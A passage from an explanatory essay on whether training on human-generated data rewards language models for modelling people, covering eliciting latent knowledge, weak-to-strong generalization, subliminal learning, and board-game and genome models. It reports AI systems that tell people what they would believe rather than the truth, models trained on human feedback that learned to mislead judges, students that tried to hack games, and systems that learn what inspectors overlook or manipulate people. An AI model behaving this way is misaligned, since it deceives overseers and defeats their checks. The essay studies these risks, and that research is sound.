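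For anchoring, they asked a model how much to allocate to some purpose, either directly or after first asking whether the amount should exceed 74%. The bias score is the difference between the answers in the two conditions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and is positive when the model shifts in the same direction as humans. They measured 32 biases this way in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination.

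Models that shared the same predictive training had more similar patterns of bias scores than models trained on the same instructions, which suggests that the instruction data did not cause the biases. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two common instruction datasets gave the same result. Changing the random seed made only a small difference.

This supports the conclusion that predictive training matters more, but it doesn't show that the models copied their biases from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, and any of these could affect the pattern. The scores before instruction training are also puzzling. Itzhak and colleagues report them for one measure of the certainty effect (a preference for guaranteed outcomes) and two of belief bias (the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

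| Measure | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Almost no bias was visible before instruction training. Itzhak and colleagues infer that predictive training leaves a hidden tendency that instruction training brings out. Base models may also answer direct questions too poorly for their biases to show. But after instruction training, two of OLMo's three scores became clearly negative, the opposite of the human bias. That is hard to explain as imitation of human mistakes.

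## Whether models trained on human answers learn the truth or the answerer

Developers who want correct answers from a model often train it on answers that people gave. If some of those answers are wrong, log loss is lowest when the model predicts the mistakes too. Even if every answer is correct, a model can fit them either by reporting the information it has about the world or by predicting what a person would say. These methods give different results only on questions that people would get wrong.

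### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera recording and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions that lead to a video people would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the system might pick one that lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake.

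A predictor that forecasts this video correctly probably contains the information that the diamond is gone. The owners therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes that people can label with confidence.

The reporter might become a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. Or it might become a human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes an ideal person as forming a belief from observations and then turning that belief into an answer. In similar notation, the two reporters compute

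$$\text{translator: } \mathrm{Answer}(q,\, T(b)) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } \mathrm{Answer}(q,\, P_H(s \mid o)),$$

where $q$ is the question, $b$ is the predictor's internal state and $T$ translates it into human concepts. $P_H(s \mid o)$ is what a person would believe about the state of the world $s$ after observing $o$.

| Scene | Video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
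|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and the thief leaves | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

If all the training scenes are like the first two, both reporters match the human labels perfectly, so the loss doesn't favour either one. If the training data includes the third scene, a person will label it "yes", and only the simulator will match that label.

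Even rare human errors can give the simulator a large advantage. Suppose people mislabel 1% of scenes in ways that a good model of them could predict. The simulator's loss is then close to zero. A translator that can't tell which labels are wrong does best by giving every label a 1% chance of error, for a loss of 0.08 bits per label. Over a million labels, the simulator's total loss is about 80,000 bits lower.

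The simulator may also be easier to learn. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano pointed out that a system already predicting people for its main task can reuse that ability to predict their answers. A translator would need new machinery to put the system's internal state into words. Language models trained on human text already predict people as their main task.

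Christiano and colleagues were more optimistic about fixing label errors than about choosing between reporters that fit correct labels equally well. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and use an AI critic to point out how the labellers might be mistaken. Developers could also recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable.

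### Better labels and penalties

To make training favour the truth over the observer's answer, developers could collect scenes that fool an observer but whose outcome someone else knows. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and label the results. A simulator of an ordinary observer would get some of these scenes wrong, but a simulator of a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick people could devise, would get them right. Even that simulator would miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands.

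AI assistants could help the labellers learn that physics. However, training a network to predict how proteins behave, for example, may always take fewer resources than training one that can also explain its predictions, so the predictor could still use physics that the labellers don't understand. A more speculative idea is to search for the model of the world that would let people predict best, and have them adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that people could recognise as a diamond.

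Other proposals keep the same labels and penalise some property of the simulator during training. Christiano and colleagues rejected a proposal if they could describe a plausible network that would defeat it. Their counterexamples show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on the networks developers actually train.

A penalty on complexity should favour the translator if the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into ours. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, even a rule for counting the people in it could be more complicated than a model of a person. The penalty also favours the translator much less if the reporter can reuse a model of humans that the predictor already contains.

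A penalty on computation should favour the translator, because the simulator must work through a person's reasoning for each question, while the translator can look up a conclusion the predictor has already reached. The counterexample is a predictor so large that looking things up takes more computation than simulating a person, whose reasoning about the training scenes may be fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues considered this one of the more hopeful approaches. They thought a dataset of questions requiring hard inferences might give the translator a lasting advantage.

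They also considered penalising reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, whereas the simulator seems to need the finished video. But suppose a thief first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft happens. A reporter that relies only on the earlier step would wrongly report that the diamond is safe, and would be penalised less than the translator.

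The Alignment Research Center then held a competition, and its *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas from 197 entries. The table lists two more proposals from the original report, followed by three from the competition.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a simulator needs only the video | A simulator that checks for the expected predictor and outputs nonsense with any other |
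| Penalise inconsistent answers about similar scenes | A simulator that also works out which answers would pass the checks |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state even when the video doesn't | A simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe |
| Penalise reporters that help another model predict people | A scrambled simulator that is useless for any other purpose |
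| Reward reporters whose answers help another AI system | A simulator that encodes useful information in details nobody can check |

### Delaying information about humans

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Christiano had earlier proposed removing the simulator's head start by postponing the facts about how people answer questions until a second stage of training.

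The argument assumes that training favours networks with short descriptions. Suppose a network's model of the world takes about a trillion bits to specify. If that model already includes people, an output that looks up what they will say might take another 1,000 bits. An output that translates the world model into language has to specify what words mean, which might take another 10,000 bits. Training would then favour the first output, which is 9,000 bits shorter.

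The proposed method has four steps:

1. Collect questions that people answer correctly, so that the two outputs should agree on them.
2. In the first stage, specify both outputs and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits.
3. In the second stage, fill in the rest of the world model, allowing only versions in which the two outputs agree on the collected questions. The people in such a version have to use language correctly. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ versions meets this condition, imposing it saves 10,000 bits, so this stage takes $N/2 - 10{,}000$.
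4. Add some questions that people get wrong, with answers from a slower and more careful process, and train the translator's output on these as well.

After step 3 the total is $N + 1{,}000$ bits, the same as for the simulator alone. The translator's definitions of words no longer add to the total, because they also narrow down what the people who use those words can be like. Step 4 is meant to break the tie. A simulator of ordinary answers gets the added questions wrong, and a simulator of the careful process might take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000.

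These numbers are only illustrative, and Christiano doubted that many of the details would hold up. The search in the second stage also takes a great deal of computation unless someone finds a shortcut. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, described more problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A simulator can also exploit the second stage by imposing another condition that saves even more bits, such as requiring the world model to be logically consistent. The translator could add the same requirement, but if the two conditions overlap, agreement between the outputs no longer saves the full 10,000 bits. Specifying which half of the world model to postpone may also take bits that a simulator doesn't need.

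Hubinger then considered requiring agreement on every question that the people in the world model should understand, not just the training questions. A network could satisfy this by modelling people who understand nothing. He called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it was basically fatal to that version.

A simpler idea is to keep information about people out of training, which fits the safety case *Thoughts on Human Models* makes for avoiding human models. Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* and decided against it, because everyday objects reveal something about the people who made them, and the answers in the training data may be enough for a model to work out how people interpret what they observe. He was also uneasy about relying on keeping facts secret from increasingly capable systems.

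Large language models learn in the opposite order to the one Christiano proposed. Predictive training teaches them about people before developers train them to answer questions, so a model of the answerer is already available by then.

### How much strong models copy from weak ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a capable model trained on flawed answers copies the flaws. The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new questions. They then trained a larger base model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the same base model on correct answers. All the models were related to GPT-4, and predictive training of the largest took about ten million times as much computation as that of the smallest.

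They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct answers} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two. A student that copied all of the supervisor's labels would recover none of it.

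| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they weren't just copying them. In the chatbot task, however, the "correct" answers are human preferences, so a student that scores higher is better at predicting people's judgements, which may be mistaken.

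To measure copying directly, Burns and colleagues counted how often the student gave the same answer as the supervisor. Suppose that a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it 70 times. If a student agrees 85 times, it must share at least 15 of the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which suggests that the students did learn some of the errors. (A student can also share a mistake because it finds the same question hard.)

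Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement and larger students had more capacity to learn the errors. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting smaller models' errors from relatively few examples.

More training can reduce this advantage. With unlimited labels, a student trained only to match them should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of its first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have increased the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory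 and experiments that too much training makes a strong model overfit to weak supervision.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagrees. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps only if the student's own answers are better than the labels. It made results slightly worse for smaller students, and none of the methods they tried worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

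### Models with a planted false answer

A model trained to imitate someone's errors may still retain the information needed to answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and Belrose trained language models to answer questions falsely when a particular character's name appeared in the prompt. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when their outputs were wrong.

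This is encouraging for attempts to extract knowledge from models, but these models were a favourable case. The researchers planted the errors themselves and used a name in the prompt to mark where they applied, whereas ordinary human labels come with nothing to mark which ones are wrong.

A probe is a simple kind of reporter, so the problem of the diamond applies to it too. If people train a probe only on questions they can answer, the direction it finds in the activations might represent either the truth or what people believe, because both would fit the training questions. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that people get wrong but that someone knows the answer to. They can easily construct these for a planted falsehood, but not for a theft that nobody could detect.

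### Human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warned that their student models may have avoided imitation unusually easily. Predictive training gives a large model little reward for learning which questions a particular small model will get wrong, and much more for learning common human mistakes, such as the misconceptions and chess blunders discussed earlier.

The trend with size could therefore reverse when the supervisors are human. A larger student may be better at answering the question, but it may also be better at predicting what a person would answer. In preliminary experiments with different kinds of artificial error, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. If human errors are easier to imitate than those of small models, the original results overstate how well students would do when trained on human labels.

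The students also benefited from predictive training on text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak labels may have needed to do little more than bring out abilities the students already had. For a task that nobody can do, the text contains no such examples, and the model may be more familiar with predicting a person's answer than with finding the correct one.

Burns and colleagues suggested using third-grade schoolchildren as supervisors in future work. Researchers could train one student model on the children's labels and another on labels from a small model that was equally accurate on the same questions. If the first student model copied more of its supervisors' errors than the second, and the difference grew with the size of the student models, that would be good evidence that a student's existing model of people makes their mistakes easier to learn.

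*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which optimising language models for human feedback taught them to mislead people. This training rewards whatever people approve of, rather than matching answers they have already given. The experiments show that the mistakes of real judges can shape what a model learns. They don't show that the models contain a human simulator, since a model can learn a misleading habit by trial and error without predicting anyone's beliefs. The same paper describes a proof by Lang and colleagues that training on human feedback can reward making results look better than they are when the judges observe only part of what happened.

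## What changes when the data do not come from humans

Training rewards a predictor for tracking whatever makes its data vary, which in human writing includes the writer. This section's hypothesis is that training on data without human choices in them provides little reward for modelling people.

The formula for log loss implies that modelling people cannot improve a predictor's score if the data do not depend on them. Suppose a program plays a board game by choosing at random among the legal moves. In a position with eight legal moves, an ideal predictor has a loss of 3 bits, and no fact about any person can lower it. If people are playing, their skill and plans make some moves much likelier than others, so information about the players can lower the loss. It remains open whether networks trained on the two kinds of data really differ in this way, and whether any useful dataset is free of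 human choices.

### Othello games by experts and by a random program

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two small transformers of the same design to predict the next move. One learned from championship games between people and the other from random legal games. Both received only lists of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the transformers' activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

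| | Random games | Championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 20 million | about 112,000 | none |
| Top predictions that were illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% | 93.29% |
| Lowest error of the board probes | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

Memorised games can't explain the first column. When the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%. They also edited the network's representation of a single square and checked the predicted moves against the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

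The predictions of the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. The predictions of the network trained on championship games also depended on many other squares, as we would expect if it had learned what makes a move good. This fits the hypothesis, because only the experts' games vary with strategy. However, Li and colleagues did not test whether the second network represented anything about individual players. Karvonen later ran such a test for chess ratings.

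The comparison is seriously flawed because the random dataset was almost 180 times larger. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different amounts of the same data. With 20,000 games of each type, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. The other six models, when trained from scratch, also did better on championship games. The order reversed only with the full datasets, where GPT-2's error rate was 5.6% on championship games and below 0.1% on random ones.

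This doesn't mean that human games teach the rules better, because the researchers tested each model on the type of game it had trained on, and experts reach a narrower range of positions. In those positions, a model that has learned which moves experts like will seldom pick an illegal one, even if it has learned the rules poorly. Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two networks in less familiar positions by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the other failed immediately.

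The same researchers' taxi routes help to separate the amount of data from its variety. A third model, trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, was no better at recognising that two routes led to the same place than the one trained on 2.9 million exact shortest routes. The random-walk model's much higher score therefore probably wasn't due mainly to its larger dataset.

### Human, engine and random chess

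Chess, unlike Othello, allows a comparison with skilled play by machines. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained models on random games, on human games from Lichess, and on games between the engine Stockfish and other engines. They then had opponents try to make each model play an illegal move, starting from positions in its own training data.

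The model trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 67% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. The figure was 15% for the model trained on 8 million engine games and 11% for the one trained on 16 million human games. On this test, training on skilled games had similar effects whether engines or humans played them. Balogh and Jelasity point out that next-token training on skilled games can't teach a model to distinguish illegal moves from merely bad ones, because both are rare in such games.

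The model trained on human games seemed reliable only in familiar positions. When games began with 60 random moves, its failure rate rose from 11% to 50% against the random opponent and was 86% against the strongest opponent.

Engines vary in strength, so a predictor could lower its loss by inferring how strong an engine is, just as it could by inferring a person's rating. Replacing human players with engines probably removes the reward for predicting specifically human blunders, but it leaves a reward for modelling whatever chose the moves.

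### Proteins and genomes

Evolution also leaves patterns in DNA that a predictor can learn. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, from all domains of life, to predict the next letter. The model's activations contain features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, for sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for elements of protein structure.

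In an earlier version of the paper, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues measured how mutations change the probability that Evo 2 gives a sequence. Mutations in the three letters that mark the start of a gene had a strong effect. Within genes, cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and mutations to the third letter, which often leave the protein the same, had less effect. A predictor learns this because natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations, which makes them rare in the data. But *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* notes that standard genome models still do worse than much simpler evolutionary models at interpreting some mutations, especially in complex genomes such as ours.

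Genome models also have something like an author to infer, namely the species or lineage that a sequence comes from. Most organisms use three three-letter signals to end a protein, but some single-celled organisms called ciliates use only one. Evo 2 learned the difference and needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context to recognise the ciliate version. This resembles inferring a writer's nationality from earlier words to predict a later spelling.

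Protein models show the same effect. In *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists*, Hallee, Peleg and colleagues (2025) found that these models' representations reveal whether two proteins share a taxonomic origin. This can inflate scores on tests of which proteins interact, because the real pairs in such tests nearly always come from one species and the false pairs from two. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* compared several models on 114 datasets of related proteins. ESM2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of proteins, was best overall at recovering how the proteins are related, and the models captured broad relationships better than fine ones.

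Evo 2 also provides a direct test of whether the data determine what a model learns. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data. Although the model learned from trillions of letters of other DNA, it predicted the DNA of these viruses badly, and its probabilities did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked.

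Evo 2's training data included human DNA, so the model contains information about human bodies. But training it to predict the next letter of a gene barely rewards learning how people think or behave.

### Artificial data before human text

Researchers can also generate data from simple programs. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses grids of 144 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small random network computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Each training sequence follows its own rule, which the predictor has to infer from the earlier grids. The rule takes the place of the author in the mixture formula.

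The researchers trained transformers on 164 million tokens of this data and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. In models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, the final perplexity was 4% to 6% lower than without the first stage, equivalent to 0.06 to 0.09 fewer bits per token. Starting with the automata worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text. Lee and colleagues suggest that models starting on text learn mostly shallow, local patterns at first, whereas models starting on the automata have to infer a hidden rule from the beginning.

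Most of the benefit came from the attention layers. Resetting these layers before the text stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. The researchers always replaced the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, so the models kept no vocabulary from the automata. The models probably carried over a general ability to find and use clues in the context. That ability could later help a model infer who wrote a text, although the automata contain no information about any writer.

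Other artificial data have had similar effects. Lee and colleagues cite Bloem, who found that data from randomly initialised networks can speed up later training, and work by Hu and colleagues on formal languages, such as nested brackets. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports benefits for code and informal mathematics that persist after further training.

The transfer can be very specific. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, trained small models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed, and then trained them on text. The stack training used about 1% as many tokens as the text. It raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require several dependent steps, but didn't improve text prediction. Replacing the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed,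 eliminated the gains. So did training on the stack after the text.

All of these models still learned language from human text, which made up the great majority of their training. The experiments therefore show that artificial data can prepare a network to learn from human text, but not that it can replace that text.

### Text written by other AI systems

Training data can also come from a model that learned from people. If a chatbot writes a complaint in the voice of an angry customer, the complaint depends on what the chatbot has learned about angry customers. A second model trained on the complaint is indirectly rewarded for learning about them too. It may learn a distorted picture of them, because models can imitate people inaccurately. The simulated users in Kang and colleagues' experiments, for example, listed too many preferences at once.

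Training on machine-written text also rewards a model for recognising that a machine wrote it. In the mixture formula, a chatbot is one more type of author. If chatbots wrote 10% of a corpus, and recognising them saved 0.5 bits per token on their text, the average saving over the whole corpus would be 0.05 bits per token. That is within the range that Delasalles and colleagues measured for naming a human author.

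A more speculative argument is that training on text written by earlier language models rewards a model for recognising authors similar to itself. Predicting such text requires working out what a similar network would write next. The model might do this efficiently by reusing the computation that produces its own text instead of modelling the author separately. It must first detect the similarity to use this shortcut, so the reward for detecting it grows with the amount of machine-written text in the corpus.

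This argument has two weaknesses. The only machine-written text a model encounters during predictive training is by earlier models, so anything it learns from that text describes its predecessors. It can also predict chatbots well by learning their usual phrases and formats, without using the shortcut. The mathematics implies that training rewards recognising machine-written text, but it is still a conjecture that training rewards self-recognition.

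### Subliminal learning

Text from an AI system can also change a model in ways that have no visible connection to what the text is about. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats.
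2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, for example to continue a list of numbers.
3. A second model, the student, trains on these answers.
4. The researchers ask the student about the trait, and find that it has often acquired it.

According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues removed explicit references to the trait from the data and explained the effect by the models' shared starting point. A simplified version of the explanation is as follows. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let $\delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change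 by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta$, so that

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is about. If the two models start with different parameters, $J$ differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters, using small base models that differ in known ways. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared each student's probability of naming that animal with control students' probabilities.

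| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start therefore makes a large difference in these models, but it is not necessary. The gap was smaller in a second family, OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the start and the training text differed.

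Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work in which the effect depended mostly on the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

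Students can acquire skills and behaviours as well as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at games tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may also pick up traits similar to the teacher's. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through a judge model's scores, even when the student never trains on the judge's text.

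The student acquires a preference for owls because the parameter changes that fit the numbers also affect its outputs about animals. The preference need not help it predict the numbers, whereas inferring an author can help a model predict text. A network can therefore learn things that its training loss doesn't directly reward, which limits every argument that infers what a network learns from what its training rewards.

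A teacher trained on human text might, in the same way, pass on some of its information about people through lists of numbers. But the effect is strongest between copies of one model, where the student already has the same information. The Pythia and OLMo students had all trained on text before the experiment. A better test would use a student never trained on anything people wrote. The small gains between unrelated models suggest that such a student would learn little about people.

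### Human choices in seemingly neutral data

Data that aren't about people can still depend on people's choices. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. People will use the network, so it is hard even to specify the task without describing what they need. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has similarly argued that the task matters more than the source of the feedback.

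Whether such traces reward modelling people depends on whether the choices vary within the data. If every writer in a corpus of four-option quizzes puts the right answer third 40% of the time and in each other position 20% of the time, a predictor can learn these as fixed frequencies. This saves 0.08 bits per question over guessing evenly, without distinguishing one writer from another. If instead half the writers favour the third position and half favour the second, in the same proportions, knowing which type wrote a quiz saves 0.05 bits per question over using the average frequencies, so training rewards inferring the writer's type.

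By this reasoning, a predictor of Othello games gains little from modelling the inventor of the rules, because the rules are the same in every game. With puzzles by many designers, it gains more from modelling the designers, since their habits differ. With computer code, it probably gains much more still, because programmers choose variable names, write comments for colleagues and make characteristic mistakes, all of which affect later tokens. The claims about puzzles and code are inferences from the mixture formula, not measurements.

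Biological databases reflect biologists' decisions about what to study. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* notes that they overrepresent organisms that laboratories often study, humans and their pathogens, and proteins that are easy to test. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* describes earlier work that showed protein models can give systematically higher probabilities to proteins from some species, and traced this to the training data. These probabilities therefore reflect biologists' decisions too, but a model can learn which proteins are common in the data without representing any biologist.

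### Ranking the sources

The table ranks types of data by how much they seem to reward modelling people, from most to least.

| Data | What depends on people | Reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prose and conversation | Wording, beliefs, aims and mistakes | High | Measured with author information |
| Text by AI trained on human writing | Imitated writers and characters | Fairly high | Inference |
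| Code written by people | Names, comments, habits and bugs | Moderate | Inference |
| Human game records | Skill, style and blunders | Moderate but narrow | Measured in chess |
| Puzzles designed by people | Designers' habits | Low | Inference |
| Engine games | How people built and matched the engines | Very low | Inference |
| DNA and proteins | Which organisms people studied | Very low | Inference |
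| Random legal games and cellular automata | Fixed rules only | None | Follows from how the data are made |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain because no study has compared them on a common scale. Researchers searched the Othello and genome models in the lower rows for knowledge of boards and genes, but not of people, so the evidence that these models lack knowledge of people comes mainly from how the data are produced.

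Most training sets mix several of these sources, and a small amount of human writing can restore much of the incentive to model its authors. If such writing makes up 1% of a corpus and inferring its authors lowers the loss on it by 0.2 bits per token, the average loss across the corpus falls by 0.002 bits per token. That is four times the reduction from learning to predict British spellings in the example at the start.

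## Whether models of humans make AI systems safer or more dangerous

Training on human text rewards a model for learning about people. Some safety researchers consider this a danger and want capable AI systems that know little about people. Others think a system with human-like traits is easier to predict and inspect than one without them. Which side is right seems to depend largely on what later training rewards a system for doing with its knowledge of people.

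### When the designer knows the inspector

A model of human approval captures only what people approve after a brief inspection, which can differ from what they would want on reflection. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with an AI system that designs a city's public transport. Its developers test it on data for an imaginary city and then on stranger data. Each time, the design looks sensible and comes with supporting figures and arguments. The developers must now decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

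Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.9. But if the system has learned what the inspectors overlook, the inspectors might approve 60% of its bad designs. That probability then falls to 0.6, although the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past papers for an exam, where a higher score reveals less about the student's knowledge of the subject.

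Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove the problem. When inspectors reject a design, developers will probably change the system and try again, which also favours designs that get past the inspectors. If inspectors wrongly approved 10% of bad designs, a system that produced only bad designs would have a 52% chance of getting one approved within seven attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than that inside a system that models people, because it acts less often.

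### Manipulation, bugs and simulated people

A good psychological model of people would also help a system to manipulate them, hide its activity or find gaps in their security. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think a small design change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

Knowledge of human values could also make programming errors more harmful. In one toy example, someone accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective. A system built to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, whereas one built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them. Even a system that correctly pursues human values could become a target for blackmail, because an attacker could threaten the things it values.

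Two further risks depend on how closely the model resembles a person. A detailed enough simulation might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulations "mind crime". Predicting people who pursue goals might produce a part of the system that pursues its own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly. Both risks seem smaller for a text predictor, since log loss doesn't reward simulating a whole mind.

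Kumar and Garrabrant admit that doing without human models is hard. People who write down a task tend to leave out things they care about, and a system that knows nothing about people can't infer what they left out. A system might be very good at proving theorems or manufacturing objects atom by atom, but it isn't obvious how to use those abilities to bring about a good future. Developers may also want to automate human abilities that are hard to separate from human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They conclude that developers should either avoid human models or model people very well, and that they should choose between the two early.

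### Oversight also teaches a system about people

Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah in a conversation published in 2021. By then, his main reason for avoiding human models was that systems without them would be easier to monitor. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people meant to manipulate or help them.

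Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people, but he thought the task matters more than the source of the feedback. A system that designs physics experiments needs little information about people, whereas one that sells products needs a lot. Shah favoured steering AI towards tasks of the first kind.

Garrabrant replied that oversight conveys information about people. If people judge only results, such as whether an equation's solution is correct, their feedback can be nearly independent of human psychology. If they also judge how the system reached its results, it learns what people consider good reasoning. Shah accepted this and said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. He guessed that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a number he admitted making up, but give a marketing system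 only about 1% more.

Developers face a trade-off because feedback on reasoning teaches a system about its overseers, but a system that never receives any may solve problems in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant argued that these are different kinds of risk and that researchers should work on both, since nobody knew which was greater. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought it was over a hundred times more likely to succeed than avoiding human models.

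Shah also doubted that ignorance of people would keep a far more intelligent system safe. If such a system had goals and sought more resources, it would have a reason to study the outside world, including people, and might learn quickly. Avoiding human models would then work only up to some level of capability. Garrabrant didn't disagree, and said he wasn't proposing to rely on it forever.

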